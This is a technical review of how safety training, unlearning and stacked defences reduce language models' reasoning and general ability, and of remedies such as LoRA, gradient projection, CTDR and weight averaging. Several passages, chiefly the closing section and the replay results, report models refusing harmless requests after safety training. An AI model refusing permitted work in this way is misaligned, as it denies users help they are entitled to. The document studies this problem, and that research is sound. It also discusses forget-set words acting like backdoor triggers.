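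The experiments applied DGR to DirectRefusal and to two data sets with reasoned refusals, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, using the model s1.1-7B. The reasoning score is the average over four tests, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
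|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Xie and colleagues report the gain on DirectRefusal as "+30.2%", but they mean percentage points. The rewritten data raised accuracy by 163% relative to the 18.5% obtained with the original data. Rewriting avoided about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the much smaller loss from STAR-1. In each of these cases, the model still lost at least nine points. On s1.1-32B, the original DirectRefusal data reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, with average safety of 97.0%. The rewritten data reduced accuracy to 60.1%, with average safety of 93.9%.

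Some of these losses may reflect unfinished or unusable answers more than weaker reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests, has up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%, yet the model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%. The thought and answer together could use at most 5,000 tokens, and a model that hits the limit gets no credit. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

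The size of the loss also varies between studies. Huang and colleagues reported 48.8% accuracy on MATH500 for s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal, while Xie and colleagues reported 74.4% for the same model and data with nearly identical training settings.

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues varied the data and measured how far the model's solutions to MATH500 problems drifted from its original ones. Raising the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 increased the drift and lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With 600 examples, increasing the rewritten share from none to all reduced the drift and raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and the 29.0% both appear to come from training on 600 original examples, so chance differences between runs may be large. The experiments support the link between drift and lost accuracy, but rewriting also replaces one fixed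 sentence with many different thoughts, and this variety could explain part of the gain.

The same experiments suggest another remedy, which is to use less data. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%, almost the same as with 1,000. Xie and colleagues give no reasoning scores for these models.

Other researchers have had models write their own safety data from the start. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to refuse, kept the responses that a separate safety model approved, and trained on those. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a method called OPSA, in which the model being trained writes each response and a copy with extra safety information in its prompt corrects it token by token. On average over five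 model configurations, SafeChain had the lowest scores for both safety and reasoning, ThinkSafe came second and OPSA had the highest, so better safety didn't require a larger loss of reasoning. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training signal in such methods falls on about 8% of the tokens, such as those where a response turns to refusal. Much of the rest only changes the model's style, and leaving it out should protect general ability.

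### Limiting how much the weights can change

A developer can also keep the original data and restrict how training changes the model's weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning again made the models safe but lowered their reasoning accuracy. LoRA, which restricts the weight changes to low-rank matrices, made the models about as safe and kept accuracy close to the original, with slight drops on some tests.

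The weights that LoRA adds to a matrix $W$ are a scaled product of two thin matrices,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model had changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. With LoRA, a rank of 1 was enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the difference with a simplified linear model that learns a base task (reasoning) and then a second task (safety), each using its own directions in the input. The safety data still contain a little noise in the directions that reasoning uses. Since that noise never helps to predict a refusal, full fine-tuning eventually sets the weights for those directions to zero and the model forgets the base task completely. A low-rank update has to spend its few directions on learning to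 refuse. Only the surplus rank $\Delta$, beyond what safety needs, is left to erase anything, and the resulting loss on the base task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d},\qquad d=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\max_i\sigma_i^2},$$

where $C$ is the loss from forgetting the task entirely and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the base task's weights, which measure how strongly it uses each direction. If a skill is spread over many directions, so that $d$ is 118.5, one surplus rank can destroy less than 1% of it. If $d$ is 1.2, it can destroy up to 83%.

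The theory predicts that LoRA will protect complex skills better than simple ones. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not had reasoning training, and LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and instruction following. This is consistent with the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks on any model.

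Xie and colleagues got mixed results with a quantised form of LoRA. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B reached 98.7% average safety, and its reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. With the original data it became no safer, which contradicts Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result. All three of its safety scores are identical to those of the model before safety training, so either the training barely changed the model or the table contains an error.

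### Reinforcement learning with several rewards

Fine-tuning on examples makes a model imitate text. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses that the model has written itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used it in three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** They fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful prompts with responses that assess the request, identify the harmful intent, refuse, and suggest something safe.
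2. **Data selection.** They scored the model's responses to a large pool of prompts, discarded the easiest tenth, and sampled mostly prompts of average difficulty for that model.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

Each response to a harmful prompt received four rewards, based on whether the thought identified the risk, whether the thought and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The third stage also included mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems, and cancelled the part of each safety update that conflicted with them.

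A computer can check the mathematics answers and the programs, but GPT-4o judged the safety rewards, agreeing with human annotators on 90% to 94% of a sample. Sun, Liu and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable", which is accurate only for the mathematics and the programs.

The table compares SAVeR² with fine-tuning on STAR-1 and with ordinary reinforcement learning that uses a single safety reward. The models are DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes, and capability is the average score on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU.

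| Safety training | Capability, 1.5B | Capability, 7B | Capability, 14B | Jailbreaks resisted, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 | 53.2% |
| STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 | 89.6% |
| Single reward | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 | 99.2% |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 | 98.4% |

With SAVeR², average capability changed by −0.7 to +1.5 points, but some individual scores changed more. The 14B model's MMLU score fell by 3.1 points, and the 7B model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop of ten problems out of 166. The 1.5B and 14B models each gained 3.3 points on AIME24, equivalent to solving one more problem.

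The four rewards and the protection for reasoning explain only part of the difference from *Safety Tax*, because training with the single reward also lowered scores by less than four points. Removing the reasoning problems from the 7B model's training lowered its score on 500 mathematics problems only from 93.1% to 90.6%. SAVeR² had its clearest advantage on a test of whether the chain of thought correctly identifies the risk in a request, where the 7B model scored 78%, compared with 27% for the single reward.

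Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is by far the largest model in these comparisons. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They report no mathematics or programming scores for it, so the effect on its multi-step reasoning is unknown.

Reinforcement learning sometimes reduces capability more than this. When Latif and colleagues applied it to VibeThinker-3B, accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0% with no clear gain in safety. ESPG worked better. This method tries small random changes to the weights, moves towards those that score well, and keeps pulling the model back towards its original weights. With only 30 prompts, it lowered unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem than before. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two methods used different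 amounts of data.

### Reasoning losses and MMLU

The losses in *Safety Tax* are far larger than the 0.7 points that Zephyr-7B lost on MMLU after RMU, but that drop was unusually small even for unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found drops of more than 5% on MMLU and MT-Bench in almost every case except that one. The safety-training and unlearning studies also differ in what they test and how they train their models.

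Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated these factors in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* by running both kinds of test on the same models. They used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from two DeepSeek reasoning models, and found that the chain of thought often still contained knowledge that no longer appeared in the final answer. They therefore added a term that pushes activations on thoughts about the forget text towards the random vector too. A further version, R²MU, adds a retain term that holds activations on worked mathematics solutions fixed. They measured reasoning as the average score on AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA.

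| Method | MMLU, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | MMLU, 14B | Reasoning, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00% | 52.74% | 73.35% | 65.71% |
| RMU | 46.00% | 49.47% | 68.22% | 48.88% |
| RMU and thought term | 45.55% | 0.00% | 68.23% | 16.86% |
| R²MU | 46.36% | 52.63% | 68.44% | 63.00% |

On the 14B model, RMU lowered MMLU by 5.1 points and reasoning by 16.8. On the 8B model, it lowered MMLU by 7.0 points and reasoning by 3.3, so the change in one score does not predict the change in the other. The thought term destroyed the 8B model's reasoning but left its MMLU score within a point of that of the R²MU model, which reasoned as well as the original.

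The format of the tests explains part of this. On MMLU, a model that has lost its ability to reason can still recognise the right option. AIME24 and MATH500 require a worked answer, so guessing gains almost nothing. GPQA is multiple choice, but the 8B model with the thought term scored zero on it, well below chance, so it had stopped giving usable answers.

Errors accumulate over longer chains of reasoning. As a rough illustration, if training adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake to every step, a one-step answer is still right 99% of the time, but a 50-step argument is right only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). Reasoning models can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller.

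The third difference is the data. RMU's usual retain set is Wikipedia text, which has no long chains of thought, and Huang and colleagues' safety training had no retain set at all. With worked solutions in the retain set, the 8B model scored 52.63% on reasoning, compared with 0% without them. The solutions did little for MMLU scores, which stayed 5 to 7 points below the original on both models. When Wang and colleagues used R²MU for general safety training on the 14B model, with STAR-1 as the forget set, reasoning fell by only 0.9 points but MMLU fell by 4.8, a loss that testing only reasoning would have missed.

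The repair may not work in other kinds of model. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that R²MU severely damaged reasoning in models that also process images, and that their chains of thought often broke down into repeating words such as "wait".

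## Why a later defence undoes an earlier one, and how to prevent it

Worked solutions in a retain set can preserve a model's reasoning, but they don't preserve the protection from an earlier defence. In 57 of the 144 pairs of defences that Meng and colleagues trained, the second defence weakened the protection from the first. They examined the activations in 11 of the pairs to find the cause, then designed a repair based on what they found. Sun and colleagues used a related idea, orthogonal gradient projection, to preserve general capability.

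### Risk directions

The proposed cause is that the first defence shifts a model's activations along a direction linked to a risk, and the second defence pushes them back.

To find such a direction for safety, Meng and colleagues ran the untreated model on harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages,

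$$d_\ell=\bar h_\ell(\text{harmful})-\bar h_\ell(\text{harmless}),$$

divided by its length to give a unit vector $u_\ell$. For privacy, they compared true answers about the invented authors with altered answers to the same questions. For fairness, they compared stereotyped sentences with sentences that contradict the stereotype.

The two averages could differ because of something irrelevant, such as the prompts' vocabulary, so the researchers pushed the activations a quarter of a standard deviation each way along $u_\ell$. They kept a safety direction only if pushing towards the harmful end made the model more likely to begin its answer by complying than by refusing.

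They then tested whether a defence depends on movement along the direction. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations for the same input before and after the defence. They replaced $h_1$ with

$$h_1-u\,\big[u\cdot(h_1-h_0)\big],$$

which reverses the movement along $u$ and keeps every other change at that layer. If the risky output then becomes more likely, the defence relied on the movement. In the 1B Llama, DPO relied on seven layers and RMU on four, and the two sets overlap at layers 12 and 13.

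### Directional compatibility

For each test input, let $a$ be the distance the first defence moved the activations along the direction for its own risk, and $b$ the distance the second defence moved them along the same direction. The directional compatibility score is

$$\frac{\sum a\,b}{\sum a^2},$$

summed over the test inputs and the layers on which both defences rely. If the second defence reverses half of every shift, then $b=-a/2$ and the score is −0.5. A positive score means that it moved the activations further the same way.

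| Model | Defences | Compatibility | Share of earlier protection lost (RRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO, then RMU | −1.687 | 0.310 |
| Llama 1B | RMU, then DPO | 0.389 | −0.058 |
| Llama 1B | DPO, then NPO | −1.789 | 0.228 |
| Gemma 2B | DPO, then NPO | −0.050 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 2B | NPO, then DPO | 0.169 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then NPO | −0.099 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then task vector | 1.206 | −0.348 |
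| Qwen 1.5B | Unbias, then DPO | −0.054 | 0.048 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Task vector, then NPO | −0.014 | 0.029 |
| Qwen 7B | Unbias, then CAT | −2.207 | 0.526 |
| Qwen 7B | NPO, then CAT | −1.322 | 0.045 |

The score is negative in all eight cases that lost protection and positive in all three that kept it. If the sign were unrelated to the outcome, a perfect match like this would occur by chance once in 165 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the cases to cover different outcomes, and several share a model and a defence. Four of the negative scores are also close to zero. The score for Unbias followed by CAT uses the layers on which Unbias relies, because the two defences share none. With eleven selected cases, each trained once, the results don't establish that the pattern holds in general.

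The score is also a poor guide to how much protection a model loses. In the 2B Gemma, NPO reversed only about 5% of DPO's shift at the one shared layer, yet it undid 70% of the protection. In the 7B Qwen, CAT pushed the activations back further than NPO had moved them, but undid less than 5% of the protection. Something besides movement along these directions must also affect how much protection is lost.

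In the reversed pair on the 1B Llama, DPO lowered attack success to 46.70%, and RMU then raised it to 52.48%. The score of −1.687 means that, at layers 12 and 13, RMU pushed the activations back about 1.7 times as far as DPO had moved them, past their starting point. Even so, more than two-thirds of the protection survived, perhaps because DPO also relied on five other layers.

In the reverse order, RMU lowered the extraction score to 7.22%, and DPO then lowered it to 3.58%. The score of 0.389 means DPO added about 39% to RMU's shift along the privacy direction. The score of −1.687 is for the safety direction, so the two scores don't measure the same shift under different orders.

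RMU followed by DPO had a positive score, but its final jailbreak success rate was 55.53%, three percentage points higher than in the order with the conflict, because DPO was less effective on the unlearned model. The difference could be due to chance, but it shows that avoiding a conflict does not necessarily produce a safer model.

### Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention

The repair, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), adds a penalty to the second defence's training loss:

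$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\frac{\sum_x \max\!\big(0,\,-a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x a_\ell(x)^2} .$$

The sum covers every layer on which the first defence relies. With a single input $x$, the fraction equals $b^2$ if the second defence pushes against the first and zero otherwise. With several inputs, the ones that the first defence shifted most contribute most. The weight $w_\ell$ is larger for layers where restoring the old activations did more damage. In every experiment, $\lambda$ was 1.

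Meng and colleagues tried CTDR on six of the eight conflicts:

| Model | Defences | RRR without CTDR | RRR with CTDR | Second defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 1B | DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
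| Qwen 7B | Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

CTDR prevented the loss in all six cases and kept at least about 97% of the second defence's gain. NPO followed by CAT most closely resembles a developer adding adversarial training to an unlearned model, although the loss there was small to begin with.

Some results are better than the penalty can easily explain. For DPO followed by NPO on the 1B Llama, an RRR of −0.434 implies an attack success of about 38.6%, well below the 46.7% after DPO alone. The penalty only discourages movement against DPO's shift and does not reward extending it. The extra protection may come from a side effect of the penalty or from chance differences between training runs.

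To use CTDR, a developer needs the model from before the first defence, the model from after it, and examples of the first risk. A company that downloads a model with safety training already applied often has only the model from after the defence. The researchers did not compare CTDR with mixing examples of the first risk into the second round of training. They also report no MMLU scores for the repaired models, so CTDR's effect on capability is unknown.

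### Orthogonal gradient projection

Orthogonal gradient projection protects general capability by changing the direction of each training step. Sun and colleagues took 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. At regular intervals during safety training, they computed the gradient of the model's loss on a small batch from each set, giving two reference gradients.

The reference gradients usually overlap, so the method makes them perpendicular. It scales the first to length 1, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, and scales the remainder. This gives unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. The method then removes both directions from every safety gradient $g_s$:

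$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\langle g_s,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g_s,u_2\rangle u_2 .$$

Take a model with only two weights and one reference gradient, $(3,4)$, so that $u=(0.6,0.8)$. Let the safety gradient be $(2,-4)$. Its component along $u$ is $2\times0.6-4\times0.8=-2$, and the projected gradient is

$$(2,-4)+2\,(0.6,0.8)=(3.2,-2.4).$$

With a step size of 0.01, the ordinary step lowers the safety loss by 0.20 and raises the general loss by 0.10. The projected step lowers the safety loss by 0.16, a fifth less than the ordinary step, but leaves the general loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

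The projection formula removes the component the two gradients share, even when that part of the safety step would also have improved general ability. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains of the safety step.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on SFT followed by DPO. The jailbreak column gives a safety score against two attacks, where higher is safer.

| | Qwen 7B, MMLU | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, jailbreaks | Llama 8B, MMLU | Llama, IFEval | Llama, jailbreaks |
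|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.50 | 64.33 | 44.83 | 71.07 | 67.28 | 56.59 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.14 | 51.94 | 95.53 | 69.00 | 43.25 | 99.87 |
| With projection | 70.64 | 63.96 | 97.14 | 70.00 | 57.67 | 94.48 |
| With general data | 70.86 | 56.93 | 73.16 | 66.71 | 59.15 | 75.73 |
| With weight averaging | 72.93 | 60.44 | 73.44 | 70.21 | 62.11 | 83.29 |
| With LoRA | 64.79 | 29.39 | 100.00 | 61.21 | 16.82 | 99.93 |

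Projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction following and more than half of Llama's, while keeping most of the resistance to jailbreaks. But Qwen's MMLU score was 1.5 points lower with projection than without it. LoRA did worst in this comparison, although it preserved reasoning well in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

The headline result is less informative than these scores because it depends mostly on one test. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the "average gain", the mean relative change across ten tests, from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. One of the tests, SimpleQA, asks short factual questions. The original Qwen and Llama models answer only 3.33% and 1.90% of these correctly, so a change of two or three points is a large relative gain or loss. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement on Qwen and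 more than the whole improvement on Llama.

It is also less clear than the theory suggests what the reference data protect. When the researchers replaced both sets with 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT still recovered from 0.79% to 3.44%. Gradients from any ordinary answers may generally push the model towards answering instead of refusing.

Projection works only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. When Sun and colleagues never refreshed the reference gradients, SimpleQA stayed at 1.02% after SFT, compared with 3.61% when they refreshed them every 30 steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which studies the reverse problem of ordinary fine-tuning eroding safety. Even if training starts at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of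 the loss can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, doubling the time could therefore multiply the harm by 16. The same argument applies to projections that protect capability, although their main experiments tested other parts of the theory, not this growth rate.

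Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use activations instead of reference gradients, and train with reinforcement learning. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$, and the columns of $K$ are its inputs on general text. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK,$$

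so the layer's outputs on that text don't change at all, however large the update is. In practice, general text uses almost every direction a little, so the method protects only those above a chosen threshold. As with reference gradients, it offers no guarantee for abilities that the chosen text doesn't exercise.

### Retain data and penalties for drift

Adding retain data is the simplest remedy, but it can dilute the new training. In the table above, adding 10,000 general examples cut Qwen's jailbreak score from 95.53 to 73.16. SFT with these examples took about 40% longer than SFT with projection and used nearly six times as many tokens.

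Far fewer examples can preserve a narrow behaviour such as refusal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, using several methods to preserve its refusals. They repeated some runs with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data.

| Remedy | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, 10% harmful data |
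|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | – |
| Penalty on changes to activations | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% |
| Merging weights | 16.0% | 22.8% | – |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% |
| Replaying safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% |

Replay used only 250 safety examples and the safe model's original outputs on them. Its main drawback was overcaution. After training on the data with harmful examples, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for the penalty on activations.

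That penalty needs only a copy of the safe model and no safety data, but it failed when harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, with attack success jumping to 55.6%. Projection weakened sooner because the harmful examples directly opposed the refusals. The penalty on important weights gave little protection here, and in a separate test it cut programming accuracy from 20.7% to 8.5%. The second round of training in these experiments taught a task, so they don't show how well each remedy would work when the second round adds another defence.

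When defences are stacked, the choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. To preserve an earlier defence, the reference has to be the model that already has that defence. A penalty for drifting from the original, unprotected model works against both the earlier and the later defence. Niu and colleagues dropped the usual penalty of this kind because it pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour.

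### Weight averaging and joint training

Weight averaging needs no data and no further training. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after safety training, the developer uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

and picks an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 by testing. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with early stopping, LoRA and several penalties on a 3-billion-parameter model, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the alignment data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, too little to represent everything the model had learned.

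Every remedy tested reduced the alignment gain. Averaging does this because it scales back wanted and unwanted changes together. In the experiments on SFT followed by DPO, it gave the best MMLU scores of the four remedies on both models but lowered the jailbreak scores by 17 to 22 points. Averaging a model that has both defences with the version that has only the first would likewise weaken the second.

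Joint training avoids the problem of order by training on the data for all objectives at once. The objectives can still conflict, and the developer needs all the data at the start. A developer who discovers a new risk later has to retrain from the original model. Merging separately trained models is more flexible, because each new model only has to start from the same model as the others.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using DPO. On Mistral 7B, training for honesty alone lowered the harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4, and training for harmlessness alone lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0. The table gives the average relative gain across the three objectives:

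| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, data mixed by rule of thumb | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Joint training, conflicting data filtered out | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Plain weight averaging of separate models | 7.39% | 0.04% |
| Yang and colleagues' merging method | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Joint training on data filtered to remove conflicts did better than plain weight averaging, and the best merging method did better than both. On Llama, most of that method's gain came from a test of whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests, where its score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. Its score on the test of harmful requests fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. The comparison did not include unlearning or adversarial training, whose changes to the weights may be harder to merge.

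## Losses that general knowledge tests miss

Yang and colleagues' merged Llama model gained most on a test of harmless requests. MMLU contains no such requests, so combining safety methods can make a model refuse them without lowering its MMLU score. It can also damage harmless knowledge close to the subject removed by unlearning, or make the model fail on unrelated questions that mention that subject. Researchers have mostly measured these losses in models with one safety method, so how much they grow when methods are combined is largely unknown.

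### Neighbouring knowledge

College biology, virology and computer security are among the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material in WMDP. Together they account for 410 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, so a model that fell from 65% to chance on all three would lose only 1.2 points overall. Zephyr-7B lost the same amount when Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU, and it's impossible to tell from the overall score whether that loss was spread over many subjects or concentrated in a few.

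The method that Li and colleagues used damaged virology and computer security but spared college biology. Later results with RMU look worse. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two other models and scored two neighbouring subjects separately:

| Model | MMLU | College biology | Computer security |
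|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 60.3% | 34.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 53.8% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 58.2% | 25.0% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 56.5% | 32.6% | 35.0% |

The Mistral model with RMU scored 58.2% overall but no better than chance on college biology. Scores for the original models on these subjects are missing, but the same Llama model scored 60.4% on college biology after a modified version of RMU, so most of the Llama model's loss must come from the unlearning. Each subject score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

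The retain set is one likely cause of these losses. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology papers and code but used Wikipedia text as their retain set. They suggest that the subject-specific sets could make later methods more precise. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the protection would justify the loss of capability.

Removing only biology and cybersecurity knowledge seems to do little harm to a model's knowledge of chemistry. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured how easily prompts could draw chemistry answers out of Zephyr-7B, dividing the length of each answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. The median ratio was 1.67 for both the original model and the RMU model, and 1.57 for the model trained with NPO to remove biology knowledge. The paper concludes that RMU preserves untargeted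 knowledge better than NPO, but these differences are small, and at the 60th percentile RMU lowered the ratio from 2.00 to 1.77 while NPO on cybersecurity left it at 2.00.

Newer methods preserve much more general knowledge, but they may still damage neighbouring subjects. When Xiao and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 45.5% on MMLU with RMU alone and 63.7% with RMU and CIR. They report no scores for single subjects, so the second model may still have lost most of its knowledge of virology. Adding adversarial training can make this damage worse. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by 8 to 12 points and barely changed reasoning.

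### Forget-set words as triggers

An unlearned model can also fail on questions that have nothing to do with the removed subject. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with the name of the Covid virus, which is common in the WMDP forget set. One question asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve, and a virus is plainly not the answer. The change should make the questions slightly easier, as it did for the original Zephyr-7B. The unlearned models did much worse:

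| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with virus name | MMLU with virus name, after noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

DPO here trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know" to the forget text. One irrelevant name reduced that model to guessing. More of the usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because RMU changed scores by less than a point on eight other tests, including ones of common sense and school science.

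When the question contained the virus name, RMU did better than NPO on Zephyr-7B and on Llama-3-8B (34.4% versus 26.2%), but worse on Mistral-7B (27.2% versus 31.4%).

Dang and colleagues explain the failures by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor. A model can move its activations to RMU's random point by learning to scramble them whenever certain words appear. Those words then trigger the scrambling in harmless questions too, and the knowledge may still be in the model.

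If this account is right, a stronger push should do more damage. In RMU, the setting $c$ controls the distance to the random point, and accuracy on the altered questions fell as $c$ rose. Deeper layers need a larger $c$ for unlearning to work, which is a reason to apply RMU at an early layer. Longer phrases also did more harm. The RMU model's score fell to 52.7% with two-word phrases typical of the forget documents and to 41.8% with 16-word phrases.

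The proposed fix, random noise augmentation, adds noise to the original model's activations in the retain term. For RMU, the term becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\,\big\|h_\theta(t)-\big(h_0(t)+\delta\big)\big\|^2,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\nu I),$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the noise. The aim is to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in its activations, including those that trigger words cause. The noise takes almost no extra computation. For the four methods in the table, it changed ordinary MMLU scores by at most half a point and raised WMDP scores by 0.5 to 3.3 points. It also produced the Llama model that scored 60.4% on college biology, although that model's WMDP score rose from 31.4% to 34.6%.

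The reason the noise helps is less clear. Under the theorem that Dang and colleagues offer in support, the noise has less than an even chance of cancelling the effect of a trigger word. In RMU's retain term, the noise averages out to a constant, so it makes each training step more erratic without changing the training target. The benefit may therefore come partly from weaker unlearning. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave a misleading improvement of this kind with one version of NPO. It raised accuracy on the altered questions from 43.2% to 58.7%, but it also raised the WMDP score from 26.2% to 51.9%, so the unlearning had mostly failed. The noise raised the WMDP score much less, so weaker unlearning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

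This fix, training with noise, also weakens protection against relearning. Models trained with it recovered hazardous knowledge faster from forget-set text, and generally recovered more of it after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. For RMU, the noise did not help against phrases typical of the forget documents.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training often makes models refuse requests that are actually harmless. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested nine defences on four reasoning models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. They used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, and four moderation models judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows three of the six defences that involve training:

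| Safety training | Qwen3-8B, harmful requests answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful requests answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless requests before any of this training, so the test probably contains many requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusals should be rarer in everyday use.

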